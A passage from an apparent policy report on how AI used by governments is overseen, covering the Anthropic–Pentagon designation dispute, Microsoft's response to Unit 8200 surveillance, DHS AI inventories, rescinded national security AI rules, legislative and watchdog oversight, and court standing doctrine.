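The majority can reply that Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that it did not require malice for the others. Even so, the dictionary reading is broad enough to cover mapping software that stops working when its licence expires, since that also controls a product so as to deny its use. The defence secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the majority let Hegseth make "a clean break" without examining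 each use of Claude, so these conditions may not restrain a secretary very much. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that Congress's record describes different threats from those the majority's reading covers.

Henderson also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. OpenAI, for example, runs its own safeguards on the models the Pentagon uses, which gives it more control than Anthropic had over a deployed Claude. If those safeguards blocked a lawful request, the majority's definition of manipulation would seem to cover them.

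Together, the rulings make it hard for a supplier to limit how the government uses its AI. A supplier that writes its limits only into the contract may be unable to tell when the government breaks them, but if it builds them into the model, the government can treat the model as a security risk.

### What remains in force

The 2018 act's exclusion still applies, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. Lin ruled against the ban across the rest of the government and the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with her reading of Section 3252, according to Bot Mutiny, but held that her reading did not control the broader act.

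On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that the company's supporters include Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director. The petition was still pending on 20 November, and no decision seems to be public as of early December.

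Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the petition, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that the court is willing to do this, but not how often it declines. Appeals courts grant very few such petitions. The losing side could then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

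### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A supplier has more power when it runs the service itself. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's main signals intelligence agency, was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls in Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's cloud. The system had been in use since 2022, and sources described its goal as "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 the unit had about 11,500 terabytes of data, or roughly 200 million hours of audio, on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands. Intelligence officers told the reporters that the calls had helped to prepare airstrikes.

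Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its products for mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025 the company announced that a review had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. After the August report, it hired a law firm to investigate.

The investigators examined Microsoft's own records, such as accounts, internal documents and emails. They didn't read the stored calls, because Microsoft had promised its customers not to look at their content. The records showed how much storage Israel's defence ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said these findings supported parts of the Guardian's report, and that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry.

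This took seven weeks. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft's decision may have made the surveillance more expensive and less convenient, but probably did not end it. Microsoft also kept its other work for the Israeli military, including cybersecurity.

Even so, the case shows that a supplier's limits can protect people whom national laws neglect. Palestinians in Gaza had no realistic way to challenge Unit 8200 under Israeli law, but Microsoft's terms banned mass surveillance of anyone, including them. Anthropic's surveillance exception would not have protected them. Microsoft also risked less than Anthropic by acting, since Israel could not exclude it from American government contracts. However, Microsoft relied on journalists to find out what was on its own servers.

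### Google's limits, before and after 2025

Companies can also change their minds. Google withdrew from Project Maven in 2018 and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. Maven continued with other suppliers, so the withdrawal had less effect on what the military could do than on who built the system.

In February 2025 Google removed those two promises. No legislature voted on the change, and people who might have relied on the promises had no say in it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote at the time that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments on national security. That view may be sensible, and many people who worry about China share it. The reported Pentagon contract came a little over a year later.

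### Can private limits replace public ones?

Limits set by suppliers have some advantages. A company can adopt one in an afternoon, while Congress has argued over purchased data for years, and engineers may notice a danger before lawmakers do. A supplier's refusal can also lead to disclosure. Anthropic's lawsuit put Michael's memo and months of his emails with Amodei on the public record, and outsiders learned more from it about how the Pentagon negotiates AI contracts than the department had voluntarily disclosed. The documents contain much less about what the military did with Claude.

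However, a private limit binds only the company that sets it. The government can buy from a competitor, or run an open-weight model that no supplier controls. It can also punish a company for refusing, and the September ruling makes this easier unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it. Other suppliers may then drop some of their limits without a public dispute, and nobody outside would learn which ones.

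Private limits are therefore useful as a temporary or additional safeguard, but they are a poor substitute for law. The case for "any lawful use" would be stronger if the law covered the disputed uses. If Congress banned mass surveillance of Americans with purchased data, as some bills prompted by the dispute would, a supplier could accept an "any lawful use" clause without permitting that surveillance. The ban would apply whether the Pentagon used AI from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI, or software it wrote itself.

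The Pentagon could break a statute as secretly as it could break a contract, but Congress could require it to keep records of how it uses AI and to give an inspector with the right clearance access to them. Anthropic never had that access, and giving it to a company that competes for the same contracts would be difficult.

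## What governments publish and what they leave out

Several laws and policies require governments to publish some information about the AI they use. Nearly all of them exempt national security, and most also let police withhold details. People can learn from the published information that a system exists, but rarely whether it has affected them.

### American AI inventories

An AI use-case inventory is a government agency's published list of the AI systems it uses. President Trump ordered the first ones in 2020, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. OMB, the White House budget office, sets the rules. Its most recent guidance, *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), gave agencies until 28 January 2026 to post their lists.

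An entry describes the problem the AI is meant to solve and what it produces, and gives the supplier, the starting date and a link to any published privacy assessment. Agencies must answer more questions about "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. These include whether the agency tested the system, trained its users and set up a way to appeal. But none of the questions cover how often the system is wrong or how many people it has flagged.

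The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to file an inventory. Other agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that covers intelligence work, military command, weapons and classified networks. Maven therefore doesn't appear in any inventory.

Agencies can also withhold any information they could refuse to release under the Freedom of Information Act. They must still publish the rest of the entry, and they may not hide a system to avoid embarrassment. Agencies have sometimes withheld more than they needed to. The Department of Homeland Security reviewed the sensitive systems it had left off its inventory and decided it could disclose at least something about every one (DHS, 2024). GAO, Congress's audit office, found errors or gaps in the early inventories of 15 of 20 agencies.

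### What Homeland Security listed, and when

DHS, which includes ICE and the border agency, posted its latest full AI inventory on 28 January 2026 and updated it in July. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 83 entries from the border agency and 51 from ICE.

One of them was Mobile Fortify, ICE's face recognition app. 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* revealed the app on 26 June 2025, using leaked emails. DHS listed it in the inventory seven months later and gave May 2025 as its starting date. DHS had also updated the inventory in July 2025, after the leak, without including the app, so the some delay expected of an annual list does not alone explain the omission.

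The entry added to what reporters had found by naming the supplier, the Japanese company NEC, as Biometric Update reported. The databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

DHS rated the app high-impact, so it had to answer the extra questions. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that agents had been using the app for eight months, but ICE had not finished assessing its impact and had no appeal process. The inventory was useful here because it required ICE to disclose that these safeguards were missing.

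Federal law separately requires agencies to assess the privacy risks of many new systems, and usually to publish the result. The privacy group EPIC (2025) wrote in a letter with other organisations that an internal review had found such an assessment necessary for Mobile Fortify. Privacy officers then decided that documents written for other systems were enough.

The delay was much shorter for ELITE, a tool that Palantir built for ICE, but DHS's description of it hardly matches the one in the press. In January 2026, 404 Media reported, based on internal ICE material, that ELITE maps potential deportation targets, compiles a file on each person and scores how likely their address is to be current. The inventory appeared the same month. In it, DHS lists the tool as *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* and describes AI that extracts addresses from documents such as warrants. *From Records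 to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) adds that ICE officers have testified to using ELITE to find "target rich" areas.

Both descriptions could be accurate. The rules in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) apply only to the AI functions in a system. If a language model reads the addresses and ordinary software draws the map, DHS may only have to describe the language model. But then someone who reads the entry will not learn that the tool helps ICE decide which neighbourhoods to search. The entry also does not indicate what data ICE might add later. *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery* (Kimery, 2026) reports that ICE planned to move voter records, enriched with other data, into ELITE.

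DHS presumed that ELITE was high-impact, as the rules require for many police tools, and then decided that it was not. It reasoned that the outputs are "limited to normalized address data" and are not the principal basis for any important decision. DHS reclassified 46 of its 205 active systems in this way and kept 51 as high-impact. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls it a fallacy to treat a system as low-risk because a person reviews its output. The experiments on automation bias support her, and an officer who receives a wrong address may have nothing to check it against.

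ICE never published the legally required privacy assessment for ELITE, according to *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026).

By 3 April 2026, agencies had to give their high-impact AI the required safeguards or stop using it. DHS did not publish its answers about those safeguards until July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that DHS had filled in most of the gaps in its inventory but had also made some changes that are hard to explain. ICE relabelled a number-plate reader, in use since September 2025, as a pilot and deleted all its answers about the reader's safeguards. Limited pilots are exempt from most of the safeguards. ICE also disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025, although the January inventory had listed it as not yet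 deployed.

Levinson-Waldman and Stafford conclude in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that DHS and ICE have not met even the Trump administration's minimal standards. The missed deadline and the deleted answers support this conclusion. Still, outsiders know about these failures largely because DHS had to publish two versions of the inventory, which could be compared.

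### The 2024 rules for national security AI

In October 2024 President Biden issued separate rules for the AI that inventories leave out. White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was the main memorandum, and White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) contained the details. The framework prohibited agencies from using AI to:

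- track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights such as free speech
- infer someone's religion, ethnicity or politics from biometric data alone
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained supervision
- remove human control from the president's decisions about using nuclear weapons

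Agencies also had to list their high-impact uses each year, but they sent the list to the president's national security adviser, not the public. The public was due to get an annual count of waivers, which agencies granted to excuse an AI system from a safeguard. People could have learned from it how many waivers the Pentagon had granted, but not for which systems. Oversight officials also had to publish as much of their annual reports as secrecy allowed.

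These rules no longer seem to apply. In June 2026 the White House rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework, since agencies wrote it to carry out the memorandum. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says the old memorandum was outdated and burdened agencies with "ideological mandates". EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that the new memorandum has no comparable framework.

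Some of the banned conduct is still illegal. For example, the Constitution limits how far the government can punish speech, whether or not it uses AI. The greater loss is of rules that had less support in other laws, such as the testing requirement for casualty estimates. The new memorandum bars agencies from "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but this adds little to existing law and does not restrict the lawful purchase of location data.

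The memorandum ordered a new policy by 3 September that would include reporting requirements and follow the civilian rules where appropriate. No such policy seems to be public as of early December, so outsiders can't tell what the Pentagon or the NSA must now report, or to whom.

### Britain's register and the EU's database

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form on which public bodies explain software that significantly influences decisions about people or interacts directly with the public. Each record covers how the tool works, what data it uses and how staff review its results. The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in February 2024 and later for some other public bodies. Departments were slow to comply, and a parliamentary committee counted 33 records by January 2025.

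The standard does not apply to the intelligence agencies, and departments can withhold information if releasing it would harm national security. Police forces don't have to file records, though a few have. The Metropolitan Police publishes its figures on false alerts voluntarily and could stop doing so.

The European Union's AI Act creates a database in which suppliers and public authorities must register high-risk AI. Anyone will be able to look up a system that assesses applications for welfare benefits. But entries on biometrics, policing, migration and border control go into a section that only the European Commission and certain national regulators can read. These entries also contain less information than the public ones. Military and national security systems don't have to be registered.

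The closed section gives a regulator a list of systems to inspect, which is more than Britain requires for its police. But a migrant whom a border system marks as a risk can't use the closed section to find out that the system exists. The database will probably contain little until the postponed rules for high-risk AI apply in December 2027.

### Freedom of information requests

Inventories contain what an agency chooses to write about a system. A freedom of information request can produce the emails, manuals and test results that staff wrote for each other. Three exemptions in the American law matter most for AI:

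- **Secrets.** An agency can withhold properly classified records, which would probably include most of the file on the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.
- **Police methods.** It can withhold techniques if releasing them might help people evade the law. Border Patrol could use this to withhold which routes its algorithm treats as suspicious.
- **Trade secrets.** It can withhold confidential business information from a supplier, such as how a face-matching model works. In 2019 the Supreme Court made this easier by ruling that a company need not show that disclosure would cause it substantial harm.

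Sometimes an agency refuses to confirm or deny that it has any records. Americans call this a Glomar response, after a ship that the CIA used to recover a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA gave this answer in the 1970s when a reporter asked about its efforts to suppress news coverage of the ship.

The NSA has a sound reason for such answers. If it told people it wasn't watching that it had no file on them, anyone who got a refusal would know they were a target. But an innocent person whom software flags by mistake gets the same answer as a spy, and can't correct the error.

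US agencies normally have 20 working days to respond to a Freedom of Information Act request, but often take far longer. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for records on 6 March 2020, apparently about commercial face recognition, and later sued. ICE was still sending documents 21 months later, on 13 December 2021 (ICE, 2021), and could have replaced a face recognition tool in that time. The December instalment was the eleventh, and its page numbers had passed 1,800. It included routine emails about a weekly activities report, with names and phone numbers blacked out.

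Britain's freedom of information law has similar exemptions and does not cover the intelligence agencies. In 2024 the campaign group Privacy International obtained manuals for a Home Office tool that recommends which immigration cases to pursue, after a long dispute over its requests. The Home Office had earlier refused to release such information because it might help people get around immigration controls. People facing deportation may not have time for such a long dispute.

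### What contracts reveal

Procurement records can appear before a system is in use. For most of their larger unclassified purchases, American agencies publish the supplier, the price and a short description. An agency that wants to buy from one company without competition usually has to explain why, and the explanation can reveal what the tool does. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, ICE gave notice in August 2025 that it intended to buy an iris-scanning app and database without competition. Reporters could ask about the scanner before agents carried it, but the inventory did not list Mobile Fortify until eight months after agents had started using it.

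A contract shows what an agency bought but not how the agency used it, and it may not show how well the product works. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that some agencies struggled to find technical experts who could evaluate suppliers' proposals.

Outsiders learn less about what a government is buying when it uses flexible contracts. In August 2025 the US Army combined 75 contracts into one agreement that lets it buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's software and services over ten years. This may save money, but it leaves outsiders with fewer contract descriptions to read. A later order under the agreement may mention only software licences, even if the Army will use them for a new purpose. The Pentagon also releases most contract data after a 90-day delay, and it does not publish classified contracts.

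Subcontracting can keep a supplier's name out of public contract records. The military used Claude in Maven through Palantir, so a search of public contracts for Anthropic's name would not have revealed this use. Contractors must report many of their direct subcontracts, but the rule excludes general supply agreements that serve several customers' contracts. A model that Palantir licenses for many of its products might fall under that exception.

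The table compares what the people affected can learn from these sources. It groups citizens and non-citizens in a country together because both can read the same publications and make the same freedom of information requests.

| Instrument | What it covers | Main exemption | People in the country | People abroad whose data is collected | People where strikes fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI inventories | AI in civilian agencies | The Pentagon, intelligence agencies and national security systems | That ICE scans faces, but not whether it scanned theirs | Some border and visa tools | Nothing about targeting |
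| 2024 US framework, rescinded | National security AI | Its inventory was never public | At most, waiver counts and oversight reports | The same | The same |
| British standard | Central departments' tools that affect the public | National security, and police need not file | How some benefit or immigration tools work | Possibly how a visa tool works | Nothing about targeting |
| EU database | High-risk AI, mostly from December 2027 | Police and migration entries are closed, and military AI is excluded | Welfare or school systems, but not police ones | Very little | Nothing |
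| Freedom of information, US and Britain | Existing government records | Secrets, police methods and trade secrets | Manuals and emails, often after a long wait | General policies, but rarely whether anyone watched them | Possibly a redacted report, but rarely AI's role |
| US procurement records | Most larger unclassified purchases | Classified contracts and many subcontracts | Who sold a tool, and roughly what it does | Some suppliers, but not whose data they sold | That Palantir supplies Maven, but not whether it proposed a particular target |

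## Legislators and watchdogs who may see secrets

Published lists leave out most military and intelligence AI. Agencies keep their work on these systems from the public but show it to a few people with security clearances, whom democracies rely on to object on the public's behalf. These overseers can do this only if they hear about a system in time and understand it, and if their findings oblige agencies to act.

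### What Congress hears, and what members can say

In the US Congress, the intelligence committees oversee the spy agencies and the armed services committees oversee the Pentagon. How soon they hear about an operation depends on its legal category, as Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, explain. With the annual reports on autonomous weapons, the main duties look roughly like this:

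| What the government does | Who hears about it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Covert action | Intelligence committees | Usually before it starts |
| Military raid or strike aimed at a particular person | Defence committees | Within 48 hours, with exceptions for some war zones |
| Military cyber operations | Defence committees | In a briefing every quarter |
| Approval of a lethal autonomous weapon | Defence committees | Once a year |
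| New or updated software that proposes targets | Nobody in particular | No regular notice that the public knows of |

Committees can ask about targeting software when they review the Pentagon's budget, but they have to know what to ask.

In extraordinary circumstances, the president can at first limit notice of a covert action to eight members of Congress: the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the intelligence committees. A small group keeps secrets better but has less expertise. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the few members briefed on a secret NSA surveillance programme, told the vice president in a handwritten letter that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney". He felt unable to evaluate the programme because he could not consult his staff. The public learned of his letter only after newspapers exposed the programme in 2005.

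A member of Congress who objects to a secret programme can't easily tell voters why. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But a chamber can discipline its own members, and few have taken the risk. Committees can vote to release a secret, but if the president objects, the full chamber has to decide. Members therefore tend to hint at what they know, as Senator Ron Wyden did in 2011 when he warned that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government had secretly interpreted a surveillance law. He couldn't say what the interpretation was, and most people found out two years later from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor.

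### Six democracies compared

Malik and colleagues compared parliamentary committees in six democracies to see which could lawfully learn that their government had authorised a particular autonomous cyber weapon. Five of the six can see at least some classified material. But the laws that give them access often bar them from particular operations, especially those still under way:

- **Australia** excludes particular operations altogether, whether past, current or proposed.
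- **Britain** generally requires the committee and the prime minister to agree that a matter is not part of an ongoing operation.
- **France** withholds ongoing operations and the government's instructions about them.
- **Germany** limits its committee to the intelligence services, so the army's cyber forces fall outside it, and the government can refuse some information.
- **India** gives its defence committee no right to secret briefings.

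Only the American committees could receive such a notice, and only if the government ran the operation as covert action. Malik and colleagues attribute the pattern to a political deal, in which governments accepted scrutiny because legislators promised not to second-guess operations in progress. Under that deal, most committees can comment only when it is too late to prevent harm, though there is a reasonable case for it, since legislators who approve an operation may be reluctant to criticise it afterwards. Canada, which the paper discusses separately, has a milder rule. A minister can block the review of an ongoing operation but must give reasons, and the block ends when the operation does. The paper proposes adding a duty to notify legislators within 72 hours.

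The comparison is the authors' own interpretation of the laws. To check it, they had a language model read the laws three times in separate sessions. All three runs reached the same main conclusion as the authors but exactly matched only 53% of their individual ratings, and runs of the same model may share mistakes. The paper also doesn't mention two exceptions in the British law, under which the prime minister can ask the committee to examine an operation or the agencies can volunteer information.

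The bar on examining ongoing operations may limit oversight of AI less than it seems. A committee that can't examine a current strike could still examine the software used across strikes, unless the government argues that the software is itself part of an ongoing operation.

### Britain and the Netherlands

Britain divides oversight between legislators and judges. The Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members, drawn from both houses of Parliament. In 2017 it reported on the 2015 drone strike in Syria that killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State. The committee saw the intelligence on the threat Khan posed, but the government withheld important documents about the ministers' decision. The prime minister can also remove material from the committee's reports and decide when to release them. In 2025 the committee complained that the Cabinet Office, part of which it oversees,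 controlled the committee's staff and budget.

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, has more practical power over surveillance than the legislators have. The commissioner leads the judges who approve warrants and the inspectors who check how agencies used them, and has a panel of technical advisers. The judges see operations before they start, which the legislators cannot, but they depend on what agencies tell them. People inside MI5 knew about its problems with storing and deleting data for years before the service reported them to the commissioner in 2019. The commissioner has no role in checking the military's choice of targets.

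The Netherlands gives outsiders more access to the software. Its intelligence oversight committee, the CTIVD, employs technical specialists and can search the intelligence services' computer systems directly, so it doesn't have to rely on the documents the services choose to hand over. In a 2022 report, the committee examined tools that automatically search public and leaked data, and concluded that the law offered too few safeguards for such powerful tools.

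The committee can also give some binding orders. After a complaint by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, it ruled in June 2022 that the Dutch services had kept five bulk datasets too long and had to destroy them. The data covered millions of people, most of whom the services had no reason to investigate. Since July 2024, a temporary law has also let the committee stop certain operations against foreign hackers while they are under way. Direct inspection would cost much more in the United States, where the services are much larger, but secrecy itself does not seem to rule it out.

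### American watchdogs since 2025

The United States relies more on watchdogs inside the executive branch. Most can investigate and publish but can't order an agency to change. Several have lost much of their staff since January 2025:

| Watchdog | What it can do | Before the cuts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | See secret counter-terrorism programmes, advise and report | Four members | One member, two short of a quorum |
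| Homeland Security's inspector general | Demand records, audit, and report to Congress | About 700 staff | More than 110 fewer |
| Homeland Security's civil rights office | Investigate complaints and recommend changes | 147 staff | About 30, nearly all contractors |
| The Pentagon's testing office | Oversee realistic weapons tests and report on them | 126 authorised civilian posts | 30 posts, later 45 |
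| The Pentagon's civilian harm staff | Help commanders prevent and investigate harm | Specialists in the commands and a central office | Many left or moved to other work |

**The privacy board** lost its quorum when President Trump removed its three Democrats. A judge held two of the removals illegal, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended that ruling in July 2025 in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The case seems to have been undecided in mid-November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to side with the board's members.

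The remaining member, Beth Williams, a Republican, can still issue staff reports. One in April 2026 praised Section 702 and warned that the FBI might now be searching for Americans too rarely, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Jake Laperruque called it "a BethCLOB report", combining her first name with the board's initials, PCLOB. The warning could be right, but a full board would probably have included a dissent. A later staff report, listed on PCLOB's *Events and Press* page, criticised the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats as lacking rigour. The board's condition also matters to Europeans, because the board helps check the complaints system that Executive Order 14086 set up for them.

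**Inspectors general** work inside most large agencies. Trump dismissed more than a dozen in early 2025, and their offices have lost nearly 1,500 staff since 2024, according to FedScoop's *White House wants to downsize DHS inspector general office*. The White House has proposed cutting 85 more posts from the Homeland Security office, which is investigating how the department manages biometric data. The department's inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, told Congress that the department had blocked his access to information. The department's top lawyer had written to Cuffari that he viewed any such notice to Congress "as in bad faith". Inspectors general depend on those notices because they have few other ways to make an agency hand over records.

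**Homeland Security's civil rights office** was weak even before the department dismissed nearly all its staff in March 2025. It received about 3,000 complaints a year and didn't investigate some 70% of them, according to *Denouncing Into the Void* (Isacson, Cuéllar Torres and Horan, 2026). The figures for the office's staff come partly from testimony by the official who now helps run it. At the time of the dismissals, 778 complaints were under investigation or waiting for review. Some alleged that officers had singled people out because of their race or speech, which is also a concern about software that scores people. Between the dismissals and February 2026, the office issued no formal recommendations.

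The department now records a complaint but doesn't investigate it if the migrant who made it is no longer in ICE custody. Someone whom ICE held after a false face match and then released could therefore be denied an investigation. CBS News' *DHS gutting offices that offer civil rights and immigration liaison services* quotes the department as saying that such offices "often function as internal adversaries". Bloomberg Government's *Homeland Axing of Oversight Complied With Funding Law, GAO Says* (2025) reports that GAO found the cuts did not violate the law on withholding money that Congress had approved. A lawsuit over whether the office can still perform its legal duties was ongoing in March 2026.

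**The Pentagon's testing office** checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Hegseth cut it in May 2025 and projected savings of $300 million a year, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The team-by-team figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 posts before the cuts, fewer than the 126 reported elsewhere, but both counts agree that 30 remained. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked expertise for some programmes.

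The office does not oversee most weapons that the military develops through a fast track for prototypes. In February 2026 it oversaw about 15 of 110 such programmes, and its staff warned that the services could use the fast track to avoid tests that the law requires. An AI drone that the Pentagon wants within months could easily be developed through the fast track.

**The civilian harm staff** were the only people in the table whose main concern was people who live where strikes fall. Congress requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties and to run a centre of experts. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the Pentagon had been making progress until February 2025, when officials proposed eliminating or shrinking the centre. Hegseth hadn't announced a decision by April 2026, but the Army had already stopped paying for a database of civilian harm and for instructors who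 teach staff to challenge a mistaken target identification. The inspector general asked for a plan to comply with the law. The Pentagon's policy chief didn't agree that the Pentagon needed one, and the Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officer, said the Pentagon was still meeting its legal duties.

A former head of harm assessments at the centre told The Intercept (2026) that the report was a "whitewash" that understated the damage. But because the inspector general published it, legislators could use it. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told an Army leader "You are in violation of the law right now", according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) cites an unreleased Pentagon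 report that describes how the centre cut most of its staff while developing an AI assistant to speed up the work. An assistant could help sort through reports of deaths, but if it shares the targeting software's blind spots, it may miss the same civilians.

### What AI adds to the difficulty

Rules for telling Congress about secret operations depend on there being a distinct event to report, such as a raid. Patel points out that AI may run in the background all day, so Congress would have to decide which of the AI's outputs it should be notified about. Maven's users struck 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. One overseer working full time would need more than six years to spend an hour reviewing each.

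Overseers could review a random sample of the strikes instead. Reviewing 400 would take one person ten weeks, and if 10% of all the targets were wrong, the error rate in the sample would usually be within three percentage points of that. But overseers would need records of what the software proposed and what the officer saw, as well as good evidence of who or what was actually there. Central Command's answers about the al-Qaim strike suggest that it may lack those records. The abandoned database of civilian harm might have supplied some of the evidence.

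Updates are another problem, because each one can make earlier test results out of date. An independent office could keep a fixed set of difficult cases, such as water tankers that look like launchers, and run every new version on them. The Pentagon's testing office would be the natural place for this, but it would need more engineers.

Some of the officials best placed to understand the software have conflicting duties. Patel notes that the chief AI officers at national security agencies have to promote AI as well as check that it is safe and respects people's rights. She suggests that Congress require minimum staffing for internal oversight offices, including staff whose only job is to evaluate AI.

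### A finding that changed a practice

Secret oversight has sometimes changed how an agency uses software. Justice Department reviewers found that FBI employees often searched Section 702 messages by accident, because the FBI's system included them by default. In June 2021 the FBI changed the setting so that employees had to choose to include them. Searches for Americans fell from almost three million in the year ending November 2021 to 119,383 in the following year. About 1.9 million of the earlier searches were for a single hacking investigation, so the new setting explains only part of the fall.

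According to Nextgov, the privacy board played a major role in exposing violations of Section 702, because its members could read the classified records. The FBI admitted that it had improperly searched for people, including people arrested during the 2020 racial justice protests. Later reforms reduced the number of searches much further. Reviewers could count the searches before and after the change because the FBI's system logged each one, an advantage that overseers of AI may lack.

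## Why the people affected rarely get a hearing in court

American courts usually hear complaints only from people who can show what the government did to them. That is hard for the people whose messages turned up in the FBI's searches because, unlike the reviewers who counted those searches, they could not read the FBI's logs.

An American who suspects that a federal agency bought her phone's location data and analysed it with software would struggle to prove in court that anything happened to her. A relative of someone killed abroad in a strike planned with the help of AI, such as the brother of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, can prove the death, but American law blocks nearly every claim about it.

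### Proving that you were watched

To have standing, a person must show that they have suffered or are about to suffer a real injury, that the government is responsible for it, and that a ruling would help. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups tried to challenge Section 702. They often spoke to people abroad whom the NSA was likely to target.

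The plaintiffs lost five to four. The majority required harm that was "certainly impending" and called theirs speculative, because the government would have to target one of their contacts, use Section 702 instead of another power, get the special court's approval, succeed in collecting messages and catch a conversation with one of the plaintiffs. Some of them had flown abroad to talk in person, but Willamette Law Online's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) explains that money spent to avoid possible surveillance did not count as an injury either. The majority also rejected letting the government tell a judge privately whether it was watching them, because a terrorist could then sue to find out if he was a target.

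The woman would have a similar problem. If she sued ATF, for example, she would have to show that her phone appeared in the results of one of its searches.

Even people with false records may not be able to sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or other serious criminals because their names resembled names on a government list. The Supreme Court held that 1,853 of them could seek damages for being falsely flagged because the bureau had sent their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because their flags had stayed in the bureau's files. On that reasoning, a wrong score in an agency's database may not count as a legal injury until someone uses it.

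A leaked document can give people the proof they need to get a hearing. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed a secret court order that made a Verizon company hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer, so it could prove that the government had its records, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled the collection illegal.

### When the evidence is secret

Even if the woman could prove that an intelligence agency had watched her, the government could still invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security. Judges sometimes dismiss a case because it can't continue without that evidence.

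Justia's *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fazaga* (2022) summarises the leading recent case, in which three Muslim men in California accused the FBI of watching them because of their religion. They had unusually good evidence, because the FBI's informant had publicly described recording people at their mosques. FISA lets a judge examine surveillance records in private to decide whether the surveillance was legal, and an appeals court had held that this procedure replaced the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Howe points out in *Government can invoke state secrets privilege in lawsuit alleging unlawful surveillance* that the ruling was narrow. It did not decide whether the men's case could continue. They had sued in 2011, and by the time of the 2022 ruling no court had settled whether the FBI had acted legally.

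The privilege should matter less if the woman sues ATF or ICE over bought data, since those purchases are often unclassified. But she might not get any money, because the Supreme Court held in *FAA v. Cooper* (2012) that the Privacy Act allows damages only for financial loss. That case also began with pooled data. The Social Security Administration had given a pilot's records to transport investigators, who learned from them that he had HIV. He could not recover damages for his distress.

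### What prosecutors must tell defendants

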